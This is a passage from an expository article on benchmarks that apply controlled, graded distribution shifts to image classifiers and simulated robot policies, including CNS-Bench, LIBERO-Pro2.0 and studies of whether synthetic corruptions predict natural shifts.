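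The robustness slope is the slope of a line fitted to the change in accuracy against this distance. If accuracy falls by 10 points as the distance grows by 2 units, the slope is −5 points per unit, and a slope of 0 means the model is completely robust. The slope does not measure the starting accuracy, so a tester needs to report both.

The experiments used images resembling CIFAR-10 and ten ImageNet classes. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with distance, whereas Li and colleagues found sharp falls with noisy digits. Random augmentation raised the starting accuracy of every model tested and made the decline less steep, but accuracy still dropped by around 10 points.

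Training a small ResNet on twice as many images from the same hemisphere barely improved its robustness. A copy trained on images from the whole latent space lost no accuracy, which is unsurprising because the test regions were no longer new to it. These results suggest that the variety of the training data matters more than its quantity. In a comparison of four architectures, convolutional networks, which have assumptions about images built into their design, tended to be more robust than a vision transformer and two other models with weaker assumptions.

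A 45° turn in latent space has no known real-world equivalent. The shifted pictures look almost the same to a person, so the experiment shows that classifiers are sensitive to subtle changes but doesn't identify which changes a user should watch for.

### Sliders for weather and style

Dünkel and colleagues built CNS-Bench around 14 named shifts, which they call continuous nuisance shifts. Eight are styles, such as cartoon, painting and tattoo, and six are weather or atmospheric conditions, such as snow, fog and sandstorm. The benchmark covers 100 ImageNet classes.

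The images come from Stable Diffusion 2.0, which starts with random noise and removes it step by step, guided by a text prompt. Its images differ from ImageNet photos even without any added shift. To reduce this gap, Dünkel and colleagues learned a new "word" for each class from the ImageNet photos of that class and used it in the prompts. In a test on 100 randomly chosen classes, this raised a ResNet-50's accuracy on the generated images from 68% to 74%.

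Simply adding "in heavy snow" to a prompt either applies the shift or doesn't, and it often changes the whole picture. Dünkel and colleagues instead trained an adapter, a small set of changes to the generator's weights, for every pair of class and shift. The adapter learns the difference between a prompt that names the class and one that names the class in the shifted setting. If $\theta$ stands for the original weights and $\theta_{\text{LoRA}}$ for the adapter, the generator uses

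$$\theta^*=\theta+s\,\theta_{\text{LoRA}},$$

where the scale $s$ sets the strength. Raising $s$ with the same starting noise adds more and more snow to a similar picture. The adapter stays off for the first quarter of the steps, which determine most of the layout, so the object keeps roughly the same shape.

At high scales, the object may disappear or turn into something else. The benchmark therefore needs a filter, and Dünkel and colleagues combined four checks:

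| Check | Compares the shifted image with |
|---|---|
| CLIP, text | The name of the class |
| CLIP, text | The name of the class in the shifted setting |
| CLIP, image | The unshifted version of the image |
| DINOv2, image | The unshifted version of the image |

The filter removes an image if two checks flag it. On images that people had labelled, it caught 88% of the bad ones and wrongly removed 12% of the good ones. A filter that used only CLIP's text comparison caught 90% of the bad ones but wrongly removed 36% of the good ones. Those wrongly removed images tended to be the hard ones, so the simpler filter made classifiers look more robust than they were. In a user study, about 1% of the images left after the two-check filter didn't show the right class.

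Dünkel and colleagues generated 50 series of images for each combination of class and shift, at six scales from 0 to 2.5. Filtering reduced the resulting 420,000 images to the 192,168 in the benchmark. Because more than half of the images were removed, the choice of filter could affect the results considerably.

A failure point is the smallest scale at which a classifier $f$ gets a particular image wrong:

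$$s^*=\min\{s: f(X(s))\neq c\},$$

where $X(s)$ is the image at scale $s$ and $c$ is its true class. Counting the failure points at each scale shows whether a model fails gradually or suddenly. For snow, failures built up slowly. For the cartoon style, most of them occurred around a scale of 1.5, perhaps because classifiers switched to ImageNet's "comic book" class. In the painting style, a convolutional network called ConvNeXt failed abruptly at 1.5, while a transformer called DeiT3 failed more gradually. Failure points are only as precise as the spacing of the scales, and they ignore images that a model gets right again at a higher scale.

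The ranking of models changed for some shifts but not others. In the cartoon style it stayed the same at every scale. In the painting style, a standard vision transformer (ViT) lost less accuracy than the other architectures at a low scale but more at high ones. The order can change even in averages over all 14 shifts:

| Model | Scale 0 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 93 | 92 | 89 | 85 | 79 |
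| VMamba-B | 91 | 91 | 89 | 85 | 80 |
| ResNet-152 | 89 | 88 | 85 | 80 | 73 |
| ViT-B/16 | 87 | 86 | 82 | 77 | 69 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 87 | 87 | 86 | 85 | 82 |

CLIP scores 6 points below ConvNeXt on the unshifted images, matches it at a scale of 2 and scores 3 points higher at 2.5. A test at a single scale could have put either model ahead. However, part of CLIP's advantage may come from the benchmark. CLIP's training data probably included cartoons and paintings, and three of the four filter checks use CLIP, so the filter tends to keep images that CLIP recognizes. Large DINOv2 models, which belong to the other family used in the filter, also lose very little accuracy.

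Dünkel and colleagues conclude that VMamba, a state-space model, is more robust than the transformers and convolutional networks of similar size. They measure robustness by ImageNet-C's relative corruption error, which counts lost accuracy. VMamba and ConvNeXt have nearly the same accuracy at every scale. With the same architecture and the same ImageNet photos, pre-training without labels also reduced relative corruption error, and by more than labelled pre-training on a larger dataset did.

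The slope of the line relating ID and OOD accuracy varied with the shift and its scale. For the graffiti style, it became steeper as the scale rose. A tester who measures effective robustness therefore has to fit a new line at each degree of shift.

### Interrupting a simulated robot

Simulators let researchers control events as well as appearances. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) builds on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves objects on a table. It adds 22 static shifts, which are in place before the robot starts, and 20 runtime shifts, which occur while the robot is working. Across these shifts, objects move, cameras change position, commands arrive late and instructions use different words. The benchmark measures how often a policy, the model that controls the robot, completes the task.

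All 17 policies lost a lot of performance. Runtime shifts lowered success rates by 26.5 percentage points on average, and the ranking changed:

| Policy | Unaltered tasks | Static shifts | Runtime shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5 | 68.7 | 81.8 |
| FastWAM | 97.8 | 55.9 | 70.1 |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 76.9 |
| $\pi_{0.5}$ | 93.3 | 66.7 | 73.8 |

FastWAM ranked second of the 17 on unaltered tasks but tied for tenth under static shifts. The timing of a change can matter as much as its kind. LingBot-VA succeeded in 6.3% of attempts when the camera was changed before the task started, but in 60.8% when the camera was changed during the task.

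Combining shifts produced the most dramatic results. The $\pi_{0.5}$ policy succeeded in 92.5% of attempts when an object's colour was changed and in 70.0% after one change to the task's set-up. If the two changes caused failures independently, it should have succeeded in about 65% of attempts with both, but it succeeded in only 12.5%. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* presents such results as evidence that robustness to single shifts does not imply robustness to several at once.

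Another possible explanation is that some of the combined scenes may be impossible to complete. In all three combinations that included this set-up change, all five tested policies had success rates between 9.2% and 12.9%. There are eight test tasks, so a policy that always completes one and never completes the others would score 12.5%. It would be surprising for five different policies to share the same weakness to this extent. The researchers reviewed 1,648 task variants by hand, but each of those variants contains only one shift. Several other combinations did far less harm, with success rates of 74–83% for one pair of static shifts.

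*LIBERO-Pro2.0* controls which change occurs and when, but it has no common scale for how strong the change is. The researchers set the strength separately for each task and did not vary physical properties such as mass and friction.

### Whether results carry over to natural shifts

Controlling a shift is of little use if a model's results on artificial shifts don't predict its results on natural ones. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) examined this with 204 ImageNet models in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. Their natural shifts included ImageNetV2, a set of new photos collected by repeating ImageNet's original procedure. For each model they calculated effective robustness, the part of its accuracy under shift that its accuracy without the shift doesn't predict.

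Among models that went beyond standard training, effective robustness to image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so it accounted for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial attacks, which are tiny changes calculated to fool a model, the correlation was −0.05. Training on much larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped on several natural shifts, and it didn't always help.

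Averaging over many corruptions may have hidden some useful ones. Taori and colleagues found that a model's performance under brightness changes or Gaussian blur predicted its performance on some natural shifts better than its average across the corruptions did. But training on bright or blurred images improved performance on the natural shifts only a little.

Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (2021), in *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts*, showed that the choice of corruptions matters. They sorted 40 corruptions into six categories, such that training on one corruption tended to help with others in its category. They then built thousands of small benchmarks at random and compared 21 models' losses of accuracy on them with their losses on natural shifts:

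| Corruptions in the benchmark | Correlation with ImageNetV2 | Correlation with artistic images (ImageNet-R) |
|---|---|---|
| 6, from two categories | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| 6, from all six categories | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 18, from all six categories | 0.79 | 0.71 |

These correlations are much higher than 0.24, but the two studies measured different things. Laugros and colleagues used the plain drop in accuracy, while Taori and colleagues first removed the part that ordinary accuracy predicts. A varied set of corruptions is clearly better than a narrow one, but it is less certain whether it can identify a training method that adds robustness beyond what higher accuracy brings.

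More recently, Dünkel and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on an equal mix of ImageNet photos and generated images from CNS-Bench. Its accuracy on ImageNet-R rose from 27.3% to 37.6%, while its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos fell from 80.2% to 78.1%. The gain on ImageNet-R means the generated styles must share something with real drawings and sculptures. This is evidence that the generated images are useful for training, but it doesn't show that a model's score on them predicts its score on real ones.

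The weather shifts did less well when compared directly with real photos. OOD-CV is a collection of real photos labelled by condition, including rain, snow and fog. A classifier trained on its ordinary photos kept an accuracy of about 95% on generated weather up to a scale of 1.5, after which its accuracy began to fall. At every scale tested, it was more accurate on the generated weather than on the real weather photos. Dünkel and colleagues think this is because the real photos also differ in quality, size and noise. If so, the generated fog isolates the effect of fog, as intended, but underestimates how much accuracy a classifier would lose on foggy photos taken with a poor camera.

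The starting images in CNS-Bench, at scale 0, are also artificial. A ResNet-50 classified 91% of them correctly, compared with 80% of real ImageNet photos. The smaller set of classes explains part of the difference, and the filter probably explains some of the rest. Dünkel and colleagues acknowledge that a slider can change things other than its target, because the generator has learned which things tend to appear together in its training data. A "snow" slider might add pine trees.

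None of these studies tested whether a generated shift predicts the effect of moving a classifier to a new hospital. Such a prediction may be more likely to work for Camelyon17 than for most WILDS datasets, since its hospitals seem to differ mainly in staining, and a slider could change stain colour smoothly. The slider would leave out differences between patients and in how doctors make a diagnosis. A convincing test would be to rank the same models on generated stains and on slides from several real hospitals, then check whether the rankings agree.

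### Equal steps on the dial

Even a realistic dial may not move in equal steps of difficulty. Suppose a classifier reads a single number whose mean is $+1$ for one class and $-1$ for the other, with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. If it predicts the sign, its accuracy is $\Phi(1/\sigma)$:

| Noise, $\sigma$ | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 100.0 | 97.7 | 90.9 | 84.1 | 78.8 |

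Each step adds the same amount of noise, but accuracy falls by about 2 points at the first step and by nearly 7 at each of the next two. The ResNet-50 in CNS-Bench had a similar pattern. Its average accuracy fell by 2 points between scales 0 and 1, by 9 points between 1 and 2, and by another 8 points in the half-step to 2.5.

Severity levels don't match across corruptions either. *SwordBench* (2026) reports that, in ImageNet-C, Gaussian noise visibly lowers CLIP's accuracy starting at severity 3, while shot noise (the graininess of photos taken with little light) does so starting at severity 4. Its experiments leave out severity 5 because that level changes the images too drastically.

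The same increases in disturbance strength can affect robot policies very differently. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies with 22 kinds of disturbance at three strengths. Under mild, medium and strong motion blur, OpenVLA-OFT kept 60.5%, 28.6% and 2.2% of its normal success rate, while TBD-VLA kept about 68% at all three. When the instruction contained distracting text, OpenVLA-OFT kept only 0.5% even at the mildest strength, so the test could not show at what strength its performance began to decline.

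The units used to measure the degree of shift are partly a matter of choice. A tester could label noise by its variance instead of its standard deviation. This would change the slope of the curves and how sudden a decline looks, but not the order of the settings, which model is better at a given setting, whether two curves cross, or which model fails first on a particular image. If two curves cross, the average over the scale can favour either model, depending on how the tester spaces the settings.

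One remedy is to define the steps by how hard they are for some reference model. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) sorts its robot tasks into five levels according to the accuracy of four policies. The levels get harder for those four policies but may not for a fifth, and the method brings back the circularity of measuring a shift by the drop it causes. People can serve as the reference instead. *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) compared networks with people over a continuous range of corruption and found that no network matched people across the whole range. Human performance is a suitable reference for photos of everyday objects, but less so for satellite measurements outside visible light, which people can't see, or for microscope images that only specialists can read.

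### Control, realism and cost

| Approach | What the tester controls | What remains unrealistic | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-C | The kind and severity of 15 corruptions | Each image has one simple change, while real sites differ in many ways | 75 passes over the test photos for each model |
| Spawrious | The share of each breed's images that has a given background | The correlations are unusually strong and clean | Generating and captioning about 152,000 images |
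| Control+Shift | The regions of latent space that supply training and test images | The shift has no known counterpart in the world | A good generator for the data, and training every classifier on its images |
| CNS-Bench | The strength of 14 styles and kinds of weather | Other features can change with the target, and real photos have further defects | About 2,350 GPU-hours for adapters and images, plus hand-labelled images to test the filter |
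| LIBERO-Pro2.0 | Which of 42 changes occurs, and when | The robot and scene are simulated, with fixed mass and friction | Six rounds of human review, with more than 82 hours of video |
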